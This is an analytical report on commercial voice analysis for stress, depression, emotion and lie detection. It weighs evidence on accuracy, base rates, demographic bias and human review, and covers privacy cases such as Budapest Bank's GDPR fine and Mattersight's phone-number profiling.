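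If the tool measured stress, people who scored high the first time should have tended to score high the second time. The researchers checked this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score twice and around 0 if one person's two scores are no more alike than scores from different people. They expected at least 0.75 from a clinical-grade test. The result was −0.106, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ratings of low, moderate and high didn't agree between attempts either.

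The group's average score hardly changed, falling from 13.5 to 12.8. A company that looked only at averages would have thought the test was stable, even though a person's first score did not predict their second.

The scores also had only a weak correlation with the questionnaire (0.20), which could have arisen by chance. With 60 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.33 or more, so there may still be a weak relationship. Yawer and colleagues found that the two voice scores together accounted for about 7% of the variation in questionnaire scores.

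In Cigna's defence, all but one of the participants chose a different question the second time, and some topics may make people sound more stressed than others. But the tool also told users how much pressure they were under "day-to-day", which doesn't change in ten minutes. The participants were 26 on average and may have varied less in stress than the public does, which would lower the correlation, though probably not to zero. Two of the three researchers own shares in Aural Analytics, another speech analysis company, so they may have a commercial interest in the result. However, anyone with access to the tool could easily check the result by taking the test twice.

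Yawer and colleagues argue that speech varies too much from moment to moment for software to infer stress or depression accurately, and that more data or larger models can't solve this. Abramenko and colleagues' results partly contradict this argument. Their model improved by about two percentage points when they trained it to give similar scores to two clips of the same person. But the clips came from the same few minutes, and a model can give them similar scores by recognising the speaker.

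A better test would follow people for months and check whether the score falls when their depression lifts. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a Spanish study of patients' speech over time, notes that most existing studies measure people only once. Those studies can't show whether depression changed a person's voice or the voice always sounded that way.

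### Anxiety, psychosis and suicide risk

The evidence for anxiety resembles that for depression, partly because the two often occur together. The American Psychiatric Association describes a study in which people named as many words as they could from a category in one minute. Software was about 70% to 83% accurate at identifying those who had both anxiety and depression. This task also tests memory and concentration, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversation.

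Briganti and Lechien's review includes 35 people with schizophrenia or related disorders, from two studies. One study distinguished schizophrenia from depression with 93% accuracy, using 20 people with each diagnosis. To show that they had found a sign of psychosis, the researchers would need many more patients and some way to account for the effects of medication.

Suicide risk is harder to study because suicide is rare and a missed case can be fatal. Clarigent Health sold an app that transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to identify young people at risk, and more than 80 schools in the Cincinnati area used it. A study funded by the company found that the app could identify signs of poor mental health. But none of the schools had data showing that the app had helped prevent suicide, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office,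 shuts down website* (2025). A local juvenile court dropped the app after two years because of technical problems.

The lack of data doesn't prove that the app failed, since even 80 schools would have too few suicides to show whether it made a difference. But the schools could have counted how many of the students the app flagged were already known to counsellors, and how many proved to be in danger when a clinician assessed them. Clarigent had left its office and taken down its website by early 2025.

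### Clearance, closures and patients' outcomes

In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association called voice analysis promising but "not yet ready for use in practice". Some companies had been selling it to health services for years. Kintsugi also tried to get it approved as a medical device.

Kintsugi planned to use the FDA's De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on the market. This suggests that no voice test for depression had FDA clearance at the end of 2025. At the advisory meeting that November, an FDA official named aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism as examples of authorised digital diagnostics. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) found no generative AI product for mental health among the 1,614 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by September 2026. This doesn't rule out an authorised voice test, because software that only outputs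 a score isn't generative AI.

For its main study, Kintsugi set out to compare its software's results with clinicians' diagnoses from structured interviews with up to 1,000 adults. Such diagnoses are a better standard than a questionnaire. In its slides for the FDA meeting, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Kintsugi argued that even if the software gave no answer for 35% of patients, it would screen about 15 times as many people as doctors do now. The calculation assumes that the software would analyze every patient's speech, and it counts wrong answers as well as right ones.

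Kintsugi had closed by February 2026. It had spent $16 million on regulatory work but never submitted its application, according to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026). Chang writes in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could easily take to mean it obtained clearance. Kintsugi released its models for anyone to download. Researchers can now test them independently, but a clinic or an employer can also use them with no manufacturer monitoring for mistakes.

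Innolitics, which advises companies on clearance, blames the cost of the process. It points out that even companies with authorised products have failed, including Pear Therapeutics, which had three authorised digital treatments and went bankrupt in 2023. In Innolitics' view, such companies spend their money on the evidence the FDA requires and have none left to show health insurers that a product works in everyday care.

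A screening test can be accurate without helping anyone, for example if the people it identifies can't get treatment. Zuckerman, in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, called for randomised trials because depression and stress come and go without treatment. If a clinic screens people when they feel at their worst, many will be better three months later whatever the clinic does. Kintsugi's main study had no comparison group and, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, measured agreement with a diagnosis, not whether patients recovered.

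According to the company's slides, clinicians at one customer, Dreavita, called the software a "sixth sense" and reported a 19-fold return on their investment. Without a comparison group of similar patients whom the software didn't assess, nobody can tell whether it improved care. Briganti and Lechien's review includes a randomised trial with 200 participants, but the trial tested coaching by a voice assistant, not screening.

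A useful trial would randomly assign clinics to continue their usual practice, use voice screening, or give every patient the PHQ-9, a nine-question paper questionnaire. After six months, the researchers would compare how many patients in each group were still depressed and how many had been assessed unnecessarily. If the PHQ-9 clinics did as well as the voice clinics, the benefit would come from screening itself, and the questionnaire would be enough.

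## Who is misclassified, and what do the errors add up to?

A clinic that screens patients by voice needs to know how many of the people the software flags are really depressed. That number depends both on the software's sensitivity and specificity and on how many of the clinic's patients have depression.

### How many flags are correct

The base rate is the share of the people screened who have the condition. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have it:

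positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign gives the correct flags as a share of everyone screened. The part after it adds the false ones.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are depressed. Its software has a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%, close to the results of the largest studies. It flags 710 of the depressed patients and misses 290. It also wrongly flags 2,340 (26%) of the 9,000 patients who are not depressed. Only 710 of the 3,050 flagged patients, or 23%, are depressed.

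The table repeats the calculation for a rarer condition, and for a group in which 45% are depressed, as in Kintsugi's study of volunteers.

| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 142 | 2,548 | 58 | 5% |
| 10% | 710 | 2,340 | 290 | 23% |
| 45% | 3,195 | 1,430 | 1,305 | 69% |

A vendor could truthfully report that 69% of its software's flags were correct in a study, while a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed could find that only 23% were. The flags would still be somewhat informative in that clinic, because a flag more than doubles the chance that a patient is depressed, and only 4% of the patients the software clears are depressed.

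False alarms also accumulate if software screens the same people repeatedly. If each result were independent, 78% of people without depression would get at least one false flag in five screenings. But some errors probably come from lasting features of a person's voice, so fewer people would get a false flag, but the same people would get one repeatedly.

### When an insurer checks only the flagged claims

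Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 claims, 5% of them fraudulent, with a lie detector that performs at chance level. If the detector flags a quarter of the claims, it will flag about 12 of the 50 frauds and about 238 honest claimants.

The insurer investigates the flagged claims, finds the 12 frauds and pays all the other claims, including 38 frauds that the device missed. Its records don't show these misses, because the only frauds it knows about are the ones the device flagged. A manager who sees only these records could easily conclude that the device works.

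To find out whether the device works, the insurer would have to investigate 250 randomly chosen unflagged claims as thoroughly as the flagged ones. It would find about 12 frauds among them too if the device were useless, but a clearly lower share of fraud than in the flagged claims if it worked. The insurer would also need far more than 500 investigations, because even with a useless device the two groups would differ by five or more frauds in about a third of such comparisons.

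Allianz's fraud totals and iOCO's advice to look harder at flagged job applicants have this weakness, because neither company has published results from equally thorough checks on people the software cleared.

### Men and women

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. The most detailed recent figures compare men and women. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five audio language models on television dialogue in English, German and Japanese. For each of seven emotions, they compared the share a model recognised in men with the share it recognised in women, then averaged the gaps. Working from sound alone, four models had an average gap of 9 to 10 percentage points. The fifth had a gap of under 3 points, but it was right only 25% of the time. The gap also varied by language. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, it was about 12 points in English and 7 in Japanese.

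Pang and colleagues don't report which sex's emotions the models recognised less well. They also count every gap as positive, so chance differences on rare emotions raise the average instead of cancelling out. Overall accuracy differed between the sexes by only 1 to 5 points.

Whether a model scores higher on men or women can change from one test to another. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), which examines fairness across different collections of recordings, reports that one method scored 70% on men's anger and 60% on women's in one test, but 48% on men's and 64% on women's in another. A model that scores equally well on men and women in the vendor's test may therefore not do so on the buyer's calls.

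In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) trained two models on actors' speech and estimated how much each speaker's sex, age, race and ethnicity contributed to the errors. Sex had the largest effects. Both models made bigger errors for men on happiness and fear, and for women on the other four categories. But for anger, race mattered more than sex, with bigger errors for speakers who weren't white. These errors include both missed anger and false anger, so the result doesn't show that the models wrongly labelled these speakers as angry. The researchers divided the clips at random, so the same actors probably appear in both the training and test data.

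In depression studies, differences in scores between men and women can reflect different base rates as well as different accuracy. *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used only the audio from an extended version of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. One of its models had an F1 of 22 for detecting depressed speech in men and 62 in women. However, 74% of the women's test segments came from depressed speakers, compared with 19% of the men's. By my calculation from those shares, a program that labelled every segment depressed would score 32 for men and 85 for women. The F1 scores therefore can't show which sex the model served better.

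Kim and colleagues then trained the model to discard information about the speaker's sex. Its F1 rose to 26 for men and 64 for women, leaving almost the same gap. In larger samples, Kintsugi's software missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women, which is evidence that men can fare worse. The WhatsApp study's gap between the sexes is weaker evidence because so few depressed men took part.

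Developers have many ways to reduce such gaps. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 of them on acted and naturalistic speech in *EMO-Debias* and measured how much each one reduced accuracy. Pang and colleagues penalised their model during training for the largest gap between men and women in any language. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the average gap in recognition from 11 points to 6 and raised accuracy from 46% to 54%. In the same experiments, however, a strong fixed penalty reduced accuracy to 29%.

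### Age, race and language

There is less evidence on age. *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* describes voice screening of 865 French adults. For each condition, the researchers divided the F1 of the worst-served group by the overall F1, so a ratio of 1 would mean no group did worse than average. For depression measured by the PHQ-9, the ratio was 0.61 for sex and zero for both age and education. The zeros mean that in at least one age group and one education group, the software correctly identified nobody as depressed.

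The zero is weak evidence because only 19 people in the test set scored above the PHQ-9 threshold, and some of the four age groups may have had only one or two of them. On a different depression questionnaire, with 42 people above the threshold, the ratio for age was 0.25. This still suggests a problem with age, though the study is too small to measure it well. Age can also bring other conditions that affect speech. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026), models that used sound were worse at detecting depression among people with cognitive impairment than at detecting the impairment itself.

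The choice of questionnaire can matter as well. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* reports how an existing voice model performed on pregnant people. Given one person who scored above a questionnaire's threshold and one who scored below it, the model ranked the first higher 64.5% of the time when the questionnaire was designed around mood. With the PHQ-8, a shorter version of the PHQ-9, the figure was 51%, close to guessing. The PHQ includes physical symptoms that pregnancy itself can cause.

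In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) used a model to estimate people's anxiety about public speaking from pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer. The table compares the model's average estimates with the speakers' own ratings, by race.

| Speakers | Own rating | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| African American women | 42 | 50 |
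| African American men | 44 | 51 |
| Hispanic women | 55 | 52 |
| Hispanic men | 57 | 52 |
| White women | 50 | 50 |
| White men | 52 | 52 |

The model's average anxiety score was between 50 and 52 for every group, so it overestimated anxiety in African American speakers, who felt calmer than the others, and underestimated it in Hispanic speakers. This may simply be because the model was weak and predicted scores near the average for everyone. With only 30 speakers, six of them African American, the study is too small to show how large such errors are in general.

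In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how an unfamiliar language affects emotion recognition. They trained models on acted speech in Chinese or German and tested them on both, with four emotions to choose from. They also asked six Chinese and six German listeners, none of whom had learned the other group's language, to judge a sample of the recordings.

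| | Accuracy on Chinese | Accuracy on German |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Chinese | 91% | 63% |
| Model trained on German | 52% | 99% |
| Chinese listeners | 80% | 73% |
| German listeners | 83% | 92% |

The models lost far more accuracy than the human listeners did. The German-trained model also confused anger with happiness more often than the listeners did, so a company using it on Chinese calls could mistake a happy customer for an angry one. Language doesn't account for all of the loss, because a single actor recorded the entire German collection and the model had learned anger only from his voice.

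The effect of accent is harder to assess. Yang and colleagues excluded non-native English speakers from their study because accents could distort the acoustic measurements. A call centre can't exclude these callers, and a study that does can't be used to estimate how often the software will misjudge them.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, lists standardised reporting among the main unmet needs. Without it, one study reports a gap in F1, another a ratio and a third an estimated error, so a buyer can't easily compare the results.

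### Speech disabilities and autistic speakers

The 2025 study mentioned earlier found that emotion models performed poorly on atypical voices. People with speech disabilities face a second problem if the system also uses a transcript. Dysarthria is a group of disorders in which nerve or muscle damage makes speech slurred or uneven. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that speech recognition often gets more than 30% of words wrong for people with moderate dysarthria, and more than 60% for those with severe dysarthria. Combining sound with words usually helps a model, but for these speakers it could add a new source of error.

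None of the studies discussed here gives separate results for people with hearing loss, although software could plausibly mistake a habitually loud voice for an angry one.

The most direct evidence on autistic speakers comes from human listeners. Gibson, Schmidt-Kassow and Paulmann (2023), in *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues*, recorded six autistic and six non-autistic adults saying neutral sentences in six emotional tones. The 53 listeners were worse at recognising every emotion when the speaker was an autistic man, but only fear when the speaker was an autistic woman. The study had only three autistic speakers of each sex, so individual quirks could explain much of this.

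The autistic adults spoke more slowly and with a narrower range of loudness, but *Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech* (2026) found more variation in loudness among autistic children speaking Finnish, French or Slovak. There may be no single autistic way of speaking that developers could correct for. Neither study tested software, but emotion models use loudness and are often trained on the votes of listeners like Gibson's.

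### Errors in text and video

Systems that analyze only transcripts, not the voice, can still misjudge a dialect. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American Vernacular English. African American annotators who spoke the dialect provided the correct answers for that half. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly labeled 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English as angry, compared with 60% of those in African American Vernacular English.

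If the same rates applied to call transcripts and 5% of callers in each group were angry, the model would wrongly flag 238 of every 1,000 speakers of General American English as angry, and 570 of every 1,000 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The rates come from tweets, so the numbers for phone calls could be quite different. Also, only three annotators spoke African American Vernacular English.

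*FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) studied depression screening with two vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept images as well as text. The models were given written summaries of measurements from each person's face and voice, along with details such as the person's sex, instead of video. The results therefore concern how the models reasoned about those descriptions and don't measure bias in processing audio or video.

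In a test on 56 people, 17 of them depressed, the Qwen2-VL model flagged 54, of whom 37 weren't depressed. It found every depressed man and woman, so it scored perfectly on a common fairness measure, which compares sensitivity between groups. But only 31% of the people it flagged were depressed, barely above the 30% in the whole group, so its flags were almost useless. Phi-3.5-Vision, which was 80% accurate, found 10 of the 17 depressed people and wrongly flagged four others.

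The figures on race come from a second collection, with 44 sessions but only 11 participants. Phi-3.5-Vision's sensitivity differed by 33 percentage points between white and other participants, and Qwen2-VL's by 6 points. The researchers then prompted the models to ignore race and sex and to explain their reasoning. Phi-3.5-Vision's gap disappeared, but its answers became slightly worse than chance. Qwen2-VL's gap grew to 47 points. Eleven participants are too few to establish how biased either model is, but the Phi-3.5-Vision result shows why a fairness score has to be read alongside accuracy.

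### Can a human reviewer correct the mistakes?

Companies often defend these systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review can reduce false alarms. If clinicians interviewed the 3,050 flagged patients in the first example and recognised 90% of the false flags, only 234 people without depression would remain flagged. But the clinicians wouldn't interview the 290 depressed patients whom the software cleared, so they couldn't correct those errors.

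A reviewer also needs better evidence than the score. A clinician can get it by asking about sleep, appetite and suicidal thoughts, but a claims handler who listens again to a claimant saying "no" has little evidence to weigh against a rating of "high risk".

Some reviewers may trust the score too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The Dutch pension-fund agents may have done this when they rated calls with the emoticons on screen, and so may the prison investigators who gave one CVSA answer more weight than Whitall's medical records. Chiang and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation from a model could lead clinicians to disregard their own judgement, but they didn't test any clinicians. Reviewers can also trust the software too little, and those who ignore every flag don't benefit from the correct ones. The Chinese power company's agents said they ignored the emotion tags.

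A human reviewer may also share the software's bias. In Dorn and colleagues' study, both the models and annotators who didn't speak African American Vernacular English were more influenced by profanity than annotators who did. A reviewer who doesn't speak the dialect could therefore agree with a false anger flag, and the company would take that agreement as confirmation. The same could happen to the autistic men whom Gibson's listeners found hard to read.

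Companies could reduce these problems by asking reviewers to judge each case before they see the score, and by mixing in cases the software cleared. Withholding uncertain results, as Kintsugi and the French researchers did, only helps if the errors are concentrated in those results, but many of the people Kintsugi's software misclassified weren't borderline.

### What a false alarm costs, and what a miss costs

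Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after each kind of error. Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, evaluate models by their expected cost per person:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × base rate × share of cases missed) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate) × share of others flagged)

They counted both errors equally in their own tests, but recommend giving more weight to misses when the software is used for depression screening.

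In the clinic with 10,000 patients, the software correctly flags 710 people with depression and wrongly flags 2,340 others. Using it is better than not screening if a missed case does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. This seems likely if a false alarm only means filling in a short questionnaire, but it is less clear if the flag goes straight into a medical record or leads to treatment.

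A cheap second test can make a weak first test useful. The next table is based on three assumptions: the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity are both 88%, as cited earlier; the voice software's figures would be the same if measured against a clinician's diagnosis; and the two tests' errors are unrelated.

| Method | Questionnaires needed | Depressed patients found | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
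|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice software only | 0 | 710 | 2,340 | 23% |
| Voice software, then PHQ-9 if flagged | 3,050 | 625 | 281 | 69% |
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 10,000 | 880 | 1,080 | 45% |

Compared with giving everyone the PHQ-9, the two-step method requires about 7,000 fewer questionnaires and raises fewer false alarms, but it finds 255 fewer depressed patients. A clinic might reasonably choose it if it can't get most patients to fill in a form. Otherwise, it should probably skip the software, unless it has too few clinicians to interview everyone who scores high on the questionnaire.

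In a call centre, when the software misses an emotion, the customer is usually no worse off than without it, and a false prompt distracts the agent for only a few seconds. But the earlier estimate for realistic customer calls gave about 28 false flags for each correct one, and agents would probably stop looking at the prompts. A supervisor choosing calls to review could tolerate more false flags than an agent in the middle of a conversation. Errors do much more harm if a flag lowers an agent's pay or sends a fraud victim to the wrong team.

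In lie detection, a missed lie may cost an insurer one payment, while a false alarm may delay money that an honest claimant urgently needs. In a police interview or a prison inquiry, a false alarm can contribute to a false confession or the dismissal of a true complaint, and a missed lie can let a dangerous person go. A device that performs at chance level can't reduce either error without increasing the other, so it is no better than random guessing, however the two errors are weighted.

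Such a device can still look profitable. Suppose checking a claim costs £20 and always reveals any fraud, and each fraud found saves £5,000. Checking the 250 claims flagged by the chance-level device would cost £5,000 and save £60,000, but all of the saving comes from the checks. Checking all 1,000 claims would cost £20,000 and save £250,000. If the insurer had time to check only 250, it could pick them at random without treating anyone's voice as grounds for suspicion.

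## What can companies do with what they infer from a voice?

Callers have little chance of noticing that software is analysing their voice. The company already has a recording, so it can run the software at any time after the call without involving the caller. The message at the start of the call often mentions only quality and training, which most people would take to mean that a supervisor may check on the agent. In The Conversation's *Shhhh, they're listening*, the media scholar Joseph Turow warns that the company may be monitoring the caller too.

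The Dutch data protection authority looked at emotion recognition in customer service, wearable devices and language models, and found that people don't always know the software is in use or what data it relies on, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*. The authority called the technology "dubious and risky", according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). Even callers who know the software is in use can't easily refuse, because a man whose bank has blocked his payment, for example, needs that bank to unblock it.

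### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. Employees used the list to decide which customers to call back and ask what was wrong. The system kept the results with the recording for 45 days. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) adds that the software measured the speed, volume and tone of speech, as well as silences and interruptions.

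The Hungarian data protection authority learned of the software while working on another case. The bank's privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention, according to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, so customers could hardly have complained about the software. The bank said that explaining the analysis would make call introductions too long. It also had no technical way to exclude customers who objected, and it knew this when it planned the system.

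The authority investigated the period from May 2018 to September 2021. In February 2022 it fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It found several things wrong:

- The bank didn't tell customers about the analysis or let them object. Because the call-backs were meant to keep customers, the authority counted them as marketing, to which people have a specific right to object.
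- The bank relied on its "legitimate interest" in keeping customers and working efficiently, but never properly weighed that interest against customers' rights.
- The bank's own assessment rated the analysis as high-risk, but offered no measures that would really have reduced the risk.
- The software was poor at recognising emotions, which made the intrusion harder to justify.
- The bank also analysed its agents' voices to measure their performance, without adequate protection for them.

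The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions, but allowed other AI analysis of calls if it complied with the law. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the authority considered freely given, informed consent the only lawful basis for analysing emotions. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) adds that the authority thought the benefits would outweigh the harm only in rare situations, such as the treatment of some patients.

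The bank argued that it made no automated decisions, since an employee chose whom to call. Lewis Silkin writes that the authority disagreed because the ranking influenced the employee's choice. But the EDPB's list of breached provisions doesn't include the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, so the case is weak evidence that ranking customers breaks that rule.

A court later upheld the fine, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. But CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025) reports that appeals against Hungary's highest fines had gone "quite successfully", without naming the cases. The 2026 edition still lists the full 250 million forints as the country's highest GDPR fine, so it probably stands. The authority has since reviewed how Hungarian banks use AI, including how they check its accuracy.

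### What one recording can yield

Budapest Bank wanted an anger score, but from the same recorded call, software could also make a voiceprint of the caller, classify his accent, look for signs of depression and estimate his mood. These inferences differ greatly in reliability.

| Inference | Result in tests |
|---|---|
| Sex | 93% correct on average |
| Native or non-native accent | 90% correct for the best model, 98.5% for people |
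| Depression | Sensitivity and specificity of about 71% |
| Negative emotion in realistic customer calls | 54% of negative utterances caught by the best audio models |

The figure for sex comes from *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), which tested 13 audio language models, and the figures for accent come from *VoxSafeBench* (2026). The last two rows repeat results from Kintsugi's later model and from the calls to an automated agent. The four tests used different recordings, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a company that wanted to treat callers with foreign accents differently could probably identify them more reliably than it could identify angry callers.

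*HearSay Benchmark* also tested whether the models could guess speakers' age, education, health, income, social class, weight and accent. They did better than chance on most attributes. The labels can be crude. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025), which tests similar profiling, gives models a list of accents with separate entries for "British" and "England" but a single entry for "Asian". Its options for health include "Slightly Mentally Sick". If a company stored answers like these in a customer's file, someone reading it could mistake a guess from a short recording for a fact.

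### Profiles that follow a phone number

The best-documented commercial use of such profiles is routing calls. Mattersight, a US company, sold software that matched callers with agents. Its vice president, Andy Traba, described the process in *Using personality profiling to make call centers more efficient* (Dix, 2017). After a call, the software transcribed the conversation and inferred the caller's personality from their choice of words. It could also note signs of distress, or that the caller was getting married, having a child or moving home. It saved the personality and behavioural traits under the caller's phone number. When someone called again from that number, the software looked up the profile and chose an agent who had done well with similar people.

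Traba said this could make calls easier, or make a sale more likely by selling to people "how they naturally want to be sold to". The software relied mainly on words, so it was closer to sentiment analysis than speech emotion recognition. iOCO markets AuthentIQ, which analyses tone, for a similar use in sales.

Mattersight tested its routing by switching it on and off every two hours for 30 to 60 days. This design is better than most vendors' because the same agents work under both conditions, although the company should also vary which hours are "on". Traba reported gains of 5% to 40% in whatever the client wanted to improve, such as sales or call length. Mattersight (2012) had earlier advertised gains of 10% to 20%. But Mattersight reported the results itself, and higher sales don't show that customers benefited, since some may have bought products they didn't need.

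Mattersight also used what it learned from one client's callers to route calls for another. By 2017 it had analysed more than a billion calls and had profiles for over 100 million phone numbers, up from the 70 million reported in CMSWire's *Personality Matters in Customer Service* (2014). People phoning a client for the first time were usually already in the database, a company executive said in Smart Customer Service's *Call Center Routing May Soon Have Something in Common with Online Dating*. Dix asked whether a caller's profile could carry over from healthcare to finance, and Traba said it could.

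Traba didn't consider this to be sharing, because clients never saw the profiles. CMSWire similarly describes the people behind the numbers as anonymous. But the way somebody spoke to a health insurer could still affect how a bank handles their call, and neither the caller nor the bank's agent would know why. A phone number can also belong to a whole household, so a teenager's call could be routed according to a parent's personality.

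Mattersight told Smart Customer Service that it could "pinpoint distress", and said the purpose was to predict repeat calls. Companies could also use distress to sell things, though this is not a documented practice. A lender could use the same software to send frightened callers to staff who help people in difficulty or to staff who sell expensive loans, and greater accuracy would make the second use more harmful.

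### Health, jobs and prices

Amazon has patented a way to sell products according to a person's health or mood. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced by Public Citizen, the patent, which Amazon applied for in March 2017, describes a voice assistant that listens for coughs, sniffles and crying, and tries to tell whether the user is excited or sad. The assistant could also infer boredom, fear, accent, age and sex, and work out where the user is from background noise, according to The Next Web (2018). Turow describes an example in which the assistant notices that a woman has signs of a cold, offers her a recipe for chicken soup and, when she declines, offers to sell her cough drops.

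A patent doesn't show that a company uses the invention. Turow thought that Amazon and Google were doing little voice analysis on their smart speakers beyond recognising the owners. Amazon did sell a wristband, Halo, that it claimed could recognise emotions in the wearer's voice, but the company said it didn't use the data for its own purposes.

Companies could also look for signs of illness, such as depression, in ordinary service calls. Ellipsis Health's study of real calls makes this technically plausible, though those calls were about health. There is no documented case of a bank or shop secretly screening its customers this way. As in the earlier clinic example, most of the people flagged might not be depressed. A lender that turned away everyone flagged would discriminate against depressed people and wrongly treat others as depressed.

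Employers can already buy voice analysis of job applicants, such as iOCO's AuthentIQ. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a strong increase in AI in recruitment, including video interviews by virtual recruiters. These interviews leave employers with recordings of applicants' voices that could be analysed. Applicants who refuse voice analysis may lose the chance of a job, so their consent may not be free.

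Pricing by mood is also only a possibility. An insurer could quote a higher price to someone who sounds anxious to get cover today, and that person would see only their own quote. Turow raises similar worries about banks refusing loans and about a restaurant turning away callers who sound "low class".

Companies can also use the recordings to build new products. Mattersight built its database from its clients' calls, and Traba described call centres as "one big laboratory experiment". If a company trains a model on customers' calls, deleting the recordings later does not remove what the model learned from them. A promise to delete calls after 45 days therefore protects customers less if the company can train on them first.

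### What people know and accept

There seems to be little survey evidence on whether customers would accept emotion scores on service calls. The closest studies are about voice assistants. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Policies for Voice Assistant Applications* (2020) cites a survey of 116 owners, half of whom didn't know the manufacturer stored their recordings. If people don't know this, their continued use of the device doesn't show that they accept further analysis of the recordings.

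In focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), one young person said, "I worry about what happens to the recording of your voice". Others saw advertisements related to something they had said and concluded that companies were sharing their conversations. The advertisements don't prove this, since the companies could have inferred the same interests from searches or purchases, but the suspicion made people feel watched. The study recommends clear time limits for keeping recordings, confirmation when a company deletes them, and no use of voice data for advertising unless the user opts in.

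*Ignorance is Bliss?* (2022) collected 1,314 responses to descriptions of hypothetical assistants. People who worried more about privacy in general also worried more about these assistants, but the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.14. A general privacy survey would therefore poorly predict what people think of a particular use.

People's acceptance of emotion recognition probably depends a great deal on its purpose. Some respondents to the workplace survey described earlier welcomed software that could help employers support struggling staff, although privacy was the most common worry. Fisher expects customers to be more willing to accept AI that helps them than hidden analysis of their mood. That is plausible, but a company should ask its own customers before relying on it.

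### The case for using it

A caller who is being threatened into transferring money may be unable to ask for help and may have to speak as if nothing is wrong. In the staged bank calls described earlier, voice systems sent most frightened callers to a human once the researchers had instructed the systems to act on distress. Stopping even a few forced transfers could justify some unnecessary checks.

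The case is weaker for Budapest Bank's call-backs. Some angry customers were probably glad that the bank rang to sort out their problems. But the bank could have asked all callers to press a key if they wanted a call-back, which would have been more reliable than guessing from their voices.

A company would first have to tell callers about distress detection and let them refuse it for its use to be defensible. CMS points out that an objection is useless once the software has analysed a one-off call, so callers have to be able to refuse before the analysis starts. A standard announcement may not be enough, since most claimants interviewed about the British benefits trials hadn't taken theirs in. A direct question that the caller has to answer would be harder to miss. Clearspeed's representative treated refusal as suspicious, and the company must not do the same.

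The company should also limit how it uses a distress flag. It could use the flag to bring in a trained member of staff, give the caller more time or pause a suspicious transfer, but should hide it from the sales, pricing and recruitment departments. Turow would go further and ban all voice profiling in marketing, while still allowing companies to identify people by voice under strict rules.

DLA Piper advises companies to test such software on non-personal data before using real calls, and to stop if the results are poor. Fisher suggests tracking complaints and whether the first call solved the customer's problem. Outsiders also need access, because customers can't check a hidden system. *Your Echos are Heard* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about smart speakers, saying that their handling of data needs auditing.

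### Processing on the device and deleting the audio

If a phone or wristband analyses speech itself, the recording never has to leave the device. This is becoming practical, since Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani's small model, Aero, needs only an ordinary processor, though it is not very accurate and might run more slowly on a phone. On-device processing doesn't keep a person's mood private if the device sends the resulting score to the company. It helps even less on a service call, because the caller's voice reaches the company anyway. To protect the caller's privacy, the company would have to analyse the sound as it arrives and keep no recording.

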